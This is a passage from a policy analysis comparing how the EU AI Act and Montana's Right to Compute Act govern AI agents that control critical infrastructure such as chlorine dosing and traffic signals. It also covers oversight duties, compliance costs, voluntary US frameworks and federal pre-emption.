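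An agent that controls chlorine dosing is the hardest case to classify. The Commission's draft guidelines don't mention dosing. Chlorine protects people's health, and a bad dose can injure them, so the agent seems to fit the Act's definition of a safety component. But the draft focuses on the infrastructure's physical integrity, and an overdose leaves the pipes and pumps intact. Recital 55 also describes protections that a plant could run without, whereas many waterworks can't supply safe water without disinfection. The Act's wording supports covering the agent more strongly than the draft guidelines do, and a utility would be sensible to prepare for either outcome.

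Lawyers differ on how broad the test is. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald calls it a "narrow gateway" in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). William Fry, another Irish firm, likewise finds in *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* that the Commission resisted pressure to read the test broadly. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* stresses a second route in the guidance, under which a system qualifies if its failure would have dangerous consequences, whatever its purpose. That route could cover the chlorine agent and perhaps a battery-trading agent large enough to disturb the grid. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026) go further than the Commission on electricity in *Governing What the EU AI Act Excludes*, and think that energy distribution controllers "qualify straightforwardly".

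The Commission's examples don't settle the matter, because some of them conflict. Detecting the need for maintenance is a listed safety function, yet the draft excludes both of its predictive-maintenance examples, for roads and gas pipelines, on the ground that other safeguards remain. The draft treats a translation tool for transport staff as high-risk but not a system that forecasts grid imbalances, even though the Commission accepts that a malfunction in the forecasting system could affect grid stability.

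Most of the excluded systems produce information for a person, while the covered traffic system changes the lights itself. Legal 500 notes that under the draft, human involvement in a decision doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Even so, an operator who moves from recommendations to direct control becomes more likely to need a compliant system, which is roughly what people who want rules set before systems get more autonomy support.

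The attention to backup systems also gives operators a useful incentive to install them. A waterworks that fits an independent device to stop dangerous doses has a stronger argument that its dosing agent isn't a safety component. But the Act regulates AI systems, so if an ordinary relay takes the agent out of the high-risk class, the Act doesn't require anyone to test the relay.

### What a covered system must do

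The Act divides duties between the *provider*, which develops the system or has it developed, and the *deployer*, which uses it. For a traffic-signal agent, the provider is usually a supplier and the deployer is usually a city. The last column below is an illustration.

| Duty | Requirement | For the signal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test against thresholds set in advance, throughout the system's life | Simulate a stadium emptying, a failed sensor and an ambulance at a red light |
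| Data (Article 10) | Train and test on relevant data that represent the intended setting well enough | Include snow, school holidays and cyclists |
| Logging (Article 12) | Record events automatically; the deployer keeps logs for at least six months | Record each timing change, the readings behind it and every override |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Staff can return any junction to fixed timing |
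| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Reach an appropriate level, declare it, and withstand faults and attacks | Keep working safely when a camera fails or sends false readings |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Show before sale that the system meets the requirements | The supplier checks its own design and records |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | Collect evidence on performance after sale | Track crashes and ambulance delays |
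| Incident reporting (Article 73) | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days | Report a death within 10 days |

The supplier must also write technical documentation and instructions for use. It must run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for design, testing and correction.

Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. The supplier decides what level is appropriate for its product and must defend that choice if an authority asks. This suits a law that covers uses as different as water pressure and fire alarms, but a city comparing two agents may find that their suppliers measured different things.

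The assessment rules partly solve a problem raised by Google's cooling research, where the agent retrained every day. A supplier can describe in advance how its system may change as it learns and assess that range of changes at the start. Changes within the range then don't trigger a new assessment. A traffic-signal agent could relearn rush-hour patterns each week, but replacing its underlying model would probably require another assessment.

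A "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure has a shorter reporting deadline of two days. Because the disruption must be irreversible, a six-hour traffic jam that a city clears completely by evening might not count as a serious incident unless it also injured someone or caused serious damage. The rule could therefore miss near misses that investigators would learn a lot from.

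### Human oversight and unattended operation

Article 14 requires oversight that matches the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, although the experiments with radiologists and nurses suggest that this awareness does little to prevent over-reliance.

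The Act does not forbid unattended operation. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, and its requirement that two people confirm a result applies only to biometric identification. A signal agent could probably run overnight with nobody watching if the supplier had designed a way for on-call staff to learn of a fault and stop the agent before it did serious harm. The city would still have to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

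For traffic signals, a safe state could be fixed timing. If an agent controls a chlorine pump, its stop button would have to return the pump to conventional control instead of switching it off.

### The exemptions for point 2

Public bodies, and some private companies that provide public services, must normally assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it, but Article 27 exempts systems under point 2. Suppliers register these systems with national authorities instead of in the EU-wide database. There is a reasonable case for keeping them out of that database, because a public list of the AI that protects power stations would be useful to attackers.

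People affected by a point 2 system also have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of its role in a decision about them. Butt and colleagues argue that this matters most when several systems interact. In their example, one agent changes the traffic lights while another cuts power along the same road. Each may meet the rules that apply to it, but a resident harmed by the combined effect has no single authority to turn to.

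One explanation for the exemptions is that lawmakers expected other EU laws to protect infrastructure already. Those laws deal with reliability and cybersecurity, and none gives a resident the right to learn how an automated decision was made. Data-protection law gives some rights, but only against one organisation at a time. Revised product-liability rules let courts order a company to disclose technical documents, but the resident has to sue first.

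The missing assessment probably matters little for a wrong chlorine dose, because risk management already has to address health. It would matter more for an agent that chooses which district loses power in a shortage, because the agent could work perfectly and still cut off the same poor neighbourhood every time. Butt and colleagues propose 25 governance measures to fill the gap, but have only traced them through scenarios on paper.

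### How the duties moved to December 2027

The high-risk duties for point 2 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed a delay that would have linked the start of the duties to the availability of technical standards, but the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, preferred fixed dates. Butt and colleagues record the Parliament's vote on 26 March 2026 as 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions. The vote covered the whole package, so the 45 opponents may have objected to something other than the delay. Banks, which face high-risk duties for their own AI systems, welcomed the extra time, as Clancy (2026) reported in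 *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

The Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules mainly because both the standards and the appointment of national enforcement authorities were late. They argued that starting on time risked a significant increase in costs. The argument has some force, because a company can't easily prove compliance without detailed standards. It is awkward for governments to cite the late appointments, though, because they were responsible for making them.

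Civil-society groups campaigned against the wider package of changes to EU digital law. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the delay combined with the Act's treatment of older systems "a loophole", according to agentliability-eu (2026).

### The reward for selling early

Lagodinsky's complaint concerns Article 111, which exempts high-risk systems from the high-risk duties if they reach the market or enter service before 2 December 2027, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

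The amending law's recitals apply the exemption to a system's type and model, not to each unit. Suppose a supplier sells one signal controller in November 2027 and 400 identical ones over the next five years, all to private road operators. None of the 401 needs a conformity assessment. A rival that launches a similar product ten days after the deadline must meet every requirement from the first sale. Companies considering an early launch would lose the exemption if they later changed the design significantly, according to Legal 500.

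The rule therefore rewards early deployment and gives suppliers a reason to leave flawed designs unfixed. If a safer version counts as a significant change, releasing it subjects the supplier to all the duties at once. A better rule might have let suppliers make safety fixes without triggering those duties, while requiring older models to comply by a fixed date.

Competition limits the damage, because AI products change quickly and a supplier that refused to replace its model for five years would probably lose customers. The 2030 deadline could also limit it, because many European waterworks and traffic departments belong to public bodies. If they count as public authorities, the deadline applies to systems intended for them, but it may be less clear whether a company owned by a city counts.

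Buyers can set stricter terms for suppliers without waiting for the law. The Commission's draft suggests that critical entities write the high-risk requirements into their purchase contracts, which they can do without revealing that they have been designated as critical. A water company buying an AI dosing agent in 2027 could refuse any product that has not had a full assessment, even if the law would let the supplier skip it.

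### Who gives the approval

Advocates of setting rules first support the Act because somebody has to examine a system before the public depends on it. Luo and colleagues found that writing down a chiller plant's limits took a lot of work, and a supplier under pressure to sell might not do that work voluntarily. Holding all suppliers to the same duties also stops a careless supplier from undercutting a careful one. Small utilities benefit in particular, because they can ask for test results they could never have produced themselves.

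However, no public authority approves a point 2 system in advance. Within Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor, as the amending law's recitals confirm. For everything else on the list, the supplier carries out the assessment, signs a declaration of conformity and starts selling. National authorities can later demand the records, order corrections or withdraw the product.

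This is much weaker than California's permits for driverless cars. Cruise needed a permit before it could operate, and even so its case showed the risk of a regulator relying on a company's own account. A supplier's declaration is still useful, because a false one can bring a penalty and the records give investigators a place to start. But point 2 doesn't require the independent check before operation that some supporters of rules first want. To require one for the most dangerous uses, such as chlorine dosing without a separate safety device, the EU would have to extend outside assessment to them.

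### Cost, missing standards and lost time

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, before the EU settled the final text. In its original proposal, the Commission took an average high-risk system costing about €170,000. It estimated €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together that is

€9,000 to €14,500 ÷ €170,000 ≈ 5% to 9% of the system's cost.

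The Commission added €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the time a user spends on human oversight. In the dosing example, oversight alone would cost the small town more than the roughly $3,000 a year the agent saved on chemicals. The city that saved $90,000 could easily afford it.

These figures exclude the largest cost for a new company, a quality management system. The supporting study, by the Brussels research institute CEPS and two consultancies, estimated that setting one up from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it costs about €71,000 a year. A €330,000 set-up cost works out at €1,650 per customer for a supplier with 200 customers and €66,000 per customer for one with five, so the requirement favours large suppliers. The amending law lets small and medium-sized companies use a simpler system, which should reduce the difference.

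The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that the estimate was far too high, partly because many companies already meet some of the requirements in their normal work. Neither side estimated the cost for a waterworks or a grid operator. In 2026 the Parliament and Council called the burden "heavier than expected" but gave no figure.

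The complaint about missing standards was still largely valid in late 2026. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Commission had recognised the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management. It helps a supplier organise its work but doesn't specify how well a signal agent must cope with a failed camera or how quickly staff must be able to stop the agent. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* stresses that the delay left the underlying duties unchanged, so suppliers have to prepare for them while much of the detail is missing.

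The objection about lost efficiency is weaker than it first appears, because the clearest savings described so far came from cooling agents, which point 2 probably doesn't touch. It has more force for traffic. Suppose a signal agent saves 100,000 drivers one minute a day and each hour is worth €12. The gain is

100,000 ÷ 60 × €12 = €20,000 a day,

or €600,000 in a month of 30 days. (These figures are invented.) One month's delay would then cost the public more than the supplier's entire quality management system. For a big city the time taken to comply could matter far more than the bill. But since the supplier assesses itself, there's no queue at a regulator's office, and a supplier that starts its risk assessment and testing during development may lose very little time.

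The Act also lets suppliers gather evidence before the assessment is complete. Under Article 60, a supplier can test an Annex III system in real conditions for up to six months, extendable by another six, if the national authority approves the plan. The people running the test must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A city could try the signal agent at ten junctions this way, with staff ready to restore fixed timing. A chlorine trial would be harder to justify. The plant would have to hold and check the treated water before releasing it, or let the agent recommend doses while operators kept control of the pump.

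## Montana's Right to Compute Act and voluntary frameworks in the United States

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), also known as SB 212, requires operators of critical infrastructure to have a risk-management policy only after the AI system is running, whereas the EU's AI Act makes suppliers assess a high-risk system before selling it. The requirement is one short section of a law whose main purpose is to protect the use of computers from government restriction. The governor signed the act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), and it took effect immediately.

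### A right to compute and the test for limiting it

The Act's definition of computational resources covers hardware, software, sensors, networks and machine learning, so it includes both an AI agent and the controller that receives its commands. If a government action restricts the private ownership or lawful use of these resources, and so infringes people's rights to property and free expression, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Government actions include laws, permits, tests and administrative practices at the state, county or town level.

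The Act's wording follows *strict scrutiny*, the most demanding test that American courts apply to laws limiting fundamental rights. Suppose a Montana county adopted the rule suggested earlier for small water utilities, which requires a tested safety device before an agent may change chemical doses without approval. If a private water company challenged the rule, the county could easily show that safe drinking water is a compelling interest. To show that the rule is necessary, the county could cite the Oldsmar incident, but it probably could not cite a case in which an AI agent had poisoned anyone. The rule is narrow, because the company could still use an agent if it installed the device or had an operator approve dose changes.

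The county would have a good chance of winning. It would probably lose if it had banned AI from every waterworks, because the narrower rule would protect customers about as well. The test is hardest to pass for rules against dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, because the government has to produce the evidence.

The right protects private ownership and use, so it might not limit state rules for town-owned waterworks. The Act is also an ordinary statute that a later legislature can amend, so it restrains agencies, counties and towns more than it restrains the legislature.

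### The shutdown duty that disappeared

The bill as introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), demanded much more of anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure.

| | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any that control a facility in whole or in part | Only those that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one |
| Shutdown | The deployer must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No such duty |
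| Fallback | A plan for running the facility without the AI | Not mentioned |
| Risk-management policy | Reviewed and tested every year | A reasonable policy, developed after deployment, that considers a recognised framework |
| Interests that can justify restrictions | Public health or safety, including the ability to shut the AI down | Protecting the public, including making sure that a facility develops a policy |

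The bill's first version was close to good engineering practice. It required deployers to consider what a shutdown might disrupt, which matters for equipment such as a chlorine pump. The bill's sponsor, state senator Daniel Zolnikov, requested the amendment that replaced these duties with a written policy, according to the Montana Legislature's copy of the amendment. The amendment includes no explanation for the change.

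The change in the table's last row could also affect later rules. Under the first version, a county that required an off switch could have cited shutdown, which was on the Act's list of compelling interests. It would now have to rely on the general wording about protecting the public. But because the phrase "in public health or safety" was dropped, governments can now invoke other kinds of public harm, such as large financial losses.

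Some descriptions of the law are out of date. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, an article by a free-market think tank in Michigan, says Montana's law includes a shutdown mechanism and an annual review, but the enacted text contains neither. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* correctly reports that lawmakers removed the shutdown requirement, so supporters are wrong to cite it as proof that the law is balanced.

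### What a Montana utility has to write

Take a hypothetical private water company in Montana whose agent sets the chlorine dose, and assume that its plant counts as a critical infrastructure facility. (The Act borrows that term's definition from an older law, which the Montana Legislature's *HB 257* (2025) extended to broadband and wired communications.)

The company first has to decide whether its agent makes a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. Colorado's 2024 AI law uses the same phrase for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. On that reading, almost nothing that a waterworks or power station does would count, including setting a chlorine dose. A court would probably choose a broader meaning so that the section has some effect.

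The exemptions are also wide. They cover narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work, in wording very close to the EU AI Act's. They also cover cybersecurity technology, which might include an agent that isolates a hacked substation. A language model that recommends a chlorine dose is probably exempt as long as an acceptable-use policy prohibits it from generating unlawful content. This exemption doesn't depend on how dangerous a wrong recommendation would be, even though the allied cyber agencies consider language models especially unsuited to safety decisions. An agent that sets the dose itself does more than provide information, so the Act is more likely to apply to it.

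If the Act covers the agent, the company must consider a recognised framework. The Act names NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably a typo for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. The company could organise its policy around the four functions in NIST's framework.

| Function | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Govern | Which manager answers for the agent, and who may switch it off |
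| Map | Which settings the agent can change, and what happens to customers if chlorination stops |
| Measure | How the agent performed on records of past storms, and how often operators corrected it |
| Manage | The dose limits, when conventional control takes over, and who investigates a fault |

A careful manager could draft this policy in a few days. It must be reasonable, but the company only has to "consider" the framework's advice, so the company could explain why it disagrees with a recommendation for a tested fallback and leave the fallback out.

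The Act requires the company to develop the policy "after deploying the system" but sets no deadline, so the company could do it the next day or the next year. A policy would be most useful in the early weeks, because staff are still finding mistakes in the limits, as Luo and colleagues did with their cooling agent.

The Act doesn't require the company to file or publish the policy and names no regulator to ask for it, so nobody outside the company has to read it. An insurer might still ask for the policy before renewing the company's cover, or a lawyer might after an accident. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) places the duty in a chapter on state agency actions that affect private property, rather than with the rules for water or power companies.

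The Act sets no penalty if the company fails to write a policy. Customers who fell ill could still sue for negligence, and the missing policy might help their case. The company might also argue that it had already complied, because a plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies the Act. Federal law requires larger water systems to have an emergency plan, and the Act doesn't explicitly require that plan to mention AI.

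### The case for permissionless innovation

Supporters of such laws often appeal to *permissionless innovation*, an idea that the policy analyst Adam Thierer developed in a 2014 book of that name. Thierer argues that governments should allow new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should first show convincingly that it will cause serious harm. He also argues that basing policy on worst-case scenarios prevents many of the best outcomes. He prefers remedies that follow actual harm, such as lawsuits, recalls and consumer-protection law.

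Zolnikov's bill also puts the burden on government to justify restrictions. Its preamble criticises the "far-reaching restrictions" that governments increasingly propose, but also acknowledges the technology industry's own warnings about public safety. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, quoted by the Mackinac Center, defends Ohio's version by arguing that "the government must justify restrictions, not the other way around". He adds that fraud stays illegal and that critical infrastructure must still follow recognised safety standards.

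Existing law covers much of the danger. Drinking water has to meet the same legal limits whether a person, a simple controller or an AI agent chose the dose, so a separate AI rule may add paperwork without making the water safer.

Supporters also argue that prior approval protects established companies, because they can spread its fixed costs over more customers than a newcomer can. ALEC, which drafts model laws for conservative state legislators, adds that businesses may avoid useful AI tools for fear of lawsuits and reporting duties. Its sister organisation, ALEC Action, reports in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* that states have considered over 2,000 AI-related bills and that more than 100 became law in 2025.

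A right to compute gives companies a way to challenge regulations. Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) stresses that innovators harmed by burdensome rules could seek redress. Established companies could also use the right to challenge safety rules they find expensive.

### People who did not choose the risk

Those who want rules first reply that money awarded by a court can't undo some harms, such as a death from poisoned water. The victim's family probably had no choice of water supplier and may never have heard that an AI agent set the chemical dose. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a faulty AI model at a bank, which may send a customer a needless fraud alert, with one at a utility, which may leave a town without power or water.

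Lawsuits also deter too little when an accident costs more than the company can pay, a weakness that the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1984. The company's expected bill is

chance of an accident × the smaller of the harm done and the amount the company can pay.

Suppose an agent saves the water company $90,000 a year but adds a 0.1% yearly chance of an accident that does $200 million of harm. The expected harm is $200,000 a year. If the company and its insurer can pay only $20 million, the company's expected bill is just $20,000, and it gains $70,000 a year on average by using the agent. Counting everyone's losses, the agent costs $110,000 a year more than it saves. (All these figures are invented.)

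Defenders of permissionless innovation have several answers. Thierer accepts precaution where a harm is likely, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, so he could support strict rules for chlorine and still oppose them for office cooling. Delay can also harm people who had no say in it, as with driverless cars. Shavell's analysis doesn't always favour regulation, because a company often knows its own equipment better than an official does.

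A government could also fix the incentive without approving each agent. If Montana required the water company to carry insurance for the full $200 million, a fair premium for the added risk would be about $200,000 a year. The company would then have to give up the agent or reduce the danger, perhaps with an interlock. This requirement might also pass the Act's test more easily than a ban.

This is a good way to address unpaid damages, but an insurer would struggle to set the premium. There are few records of agents dosing drinking water, so the insurer might not know whether the yearly risk was 0.1% or 0.001%. Insurance also pays people only after they have been hurt, so for a deadly chemical, a tested device that stops the pump still protects them more directly.

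A further weakness of Montana's Act is that it doesn't require deployers to register an agent, keep logs or report accidents and near misses. Even if regulators should wait for evidence of harm, somebody has to collect that evidence. If ten utilities each had one alarming failure with the same agent and quietly corrected it, each might think its own case was a fluke. A short incident report to a state office would help, and would hardly restrict what utilities want to do.

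### Dividing responsibility: the 2024 homeland security framework

The Department of Homeland Security published its voluntary *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* in November 2024. The framework divides the work of keeping AI safe among cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society and public bodies. It also distinguishes among attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in a system's design or implementation.

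This division helps when several companies share responsibility for one agent. If the Montana agent doses too much chlorine after a model update, the developer may blame the plant's settings, while the water company blames the update. A policy based on the framework could require the developer to announce each update and the water company to test it before use. The water company would still have to put these duties into a contract, because the framework gives neither side a right to enforce them.

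### NIST's planned profile

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for organisations of every kind, so it is rather general for a plant engineer. In April 2026 it announced a *profile*, or field-specific version, for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out what the profile should contain. The profile will help operators choose ways to manage risk and state their requirements clearly to suppliers. It should address predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and systems that lose performance gradually when conditions worsen. It is also meant to take account of old equipment and limited staff.

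Sheh and Stanley's examples include robots with redundant safety systems and optimisation software that alerts supervisors when conditions worsen. They also include agents that respond to cyber attacks autonomously, within tested guardrails. Less than a month later, CISA and its partners advised organisations to use language-model agents only for low-risk tasks. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are good. But an operator would need to know which tests are enough, and the concept note doesn't specify any.

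NIST appears not to have published a draft of the profile by early December 2026. In June, its *AI Risk Management Framework* page listed only the concept note. NIST was also revising the main framework, according to the page. Because Montana's Act refers to the framework's latest version, that revision could change what utilities there have to consider without a vote in Montana.

In September, NIST released a draft revision of its guide to securing operational technology, with comments open until 30 November. According to NIST's announcement of the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), the draft adds building automation and water systems to its introduction. The guide could help a Montana utility write the cybersecurity part of its policy, but it is not a framework for managing AI risk.

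Sheh and Stanley expect the profile to give operators "increased confidence to deploy AI agents and tools". This runs against the assumption that governance always slows adoption. Suppose half of the dosing agents on the market would save a utility $60,000 a year and the other half would cost it $80,000 in faults and wasted chemicals. A utility that can't tell them apart expects to lose

(50% × $80,000) − (50% × $60,000) = $10,000 a year,

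so it sensibly buys none. Now suppose a shared test classifies each kind correctly 80% of the time. Of the agents that pass, 80% are good, and the expected result becomes

(80% × $60,000) − (20% × $80,000) = a gain of $32,000 a year.

The test rejects many products, but utilities that would have bought nothing can now buy an agent. (These figures are invented as well.)

The benefit depends on whether the test can distinguish good agents from bad ones. If a supplier can claim to follow the profile without anyone checking, utilities may trust the agents more even though they are as risky as before. A useful profile would therefore have to describe evidence that a buyer can examine, such as a record of the agent handing control back after a sensor failed.

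Voluntary documents can also become requirements. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that federal contractors already have to follow NIST's catalogue of security controls, and that regulators have adopted other NIST publications as expectations. An operator who ignores the profile when it appears may find that a purchase contract requires it a few years later. This possibility is a reason for companies to comment on drafts and for critics of regulation to treat the profile as more than advice.

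### Similar bills in other states

Other states have been slower to follow Montana than supporters hoped. Of the bills that the Mackinac Center described in early 2026, New Hampshire's came closest. The New Hampshire Legislature's *House Bill 1124* (2026), sponsored by Representative Keith Ammon, would have created a similar right. NetChoice, a technology trade association, supported the bill in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) and wanted courts to apply strict scrutiny. After a House vote in March and a Senate vote in May, the bill ended up in interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

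Ammon also sponsored an amendment to the state's constitution saying that the right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed". It contained no test for which restrictions would be allowed and, unlike a statute, would have bound later legislatures. The House rejected it by voice vote in January, as LegiList's *CACR 6* (2026) shows.

Ohio's bill had received four committee hearings by early 2026. Nearly all the speakers supported it, and the opposing testimony concerned data centres' water use. The bill was still in a House committee in March, according to the Ohio Legislature's record, and it will lapse if lawmakers do not pass it before their two-year session closes at the end of December. A South Carolina bill modelled on Montana's went to committee in January.

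### Washington's attempts to override state AI laws

Some opponents of state AI rules would rather have Congress block them nationwide through *pre-emption*, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach pre-emption to that year's defence bill also failed.

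In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. It called for a national law to replace conflicting state rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so states' rules stay in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

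Pre-emption would help suppliers that now have to follow different rules in different states. Its value to the public depends on what replaces the state rules. A town in Montana would be better protected than it is now if Congress set a national requirement for tested interlocks, but if Congress only forbade state AI rules, Montana could lose even its requirement to write a policy. The EPA left a similar gap in the water sector when it withdrew its cybersecurity memorandum.
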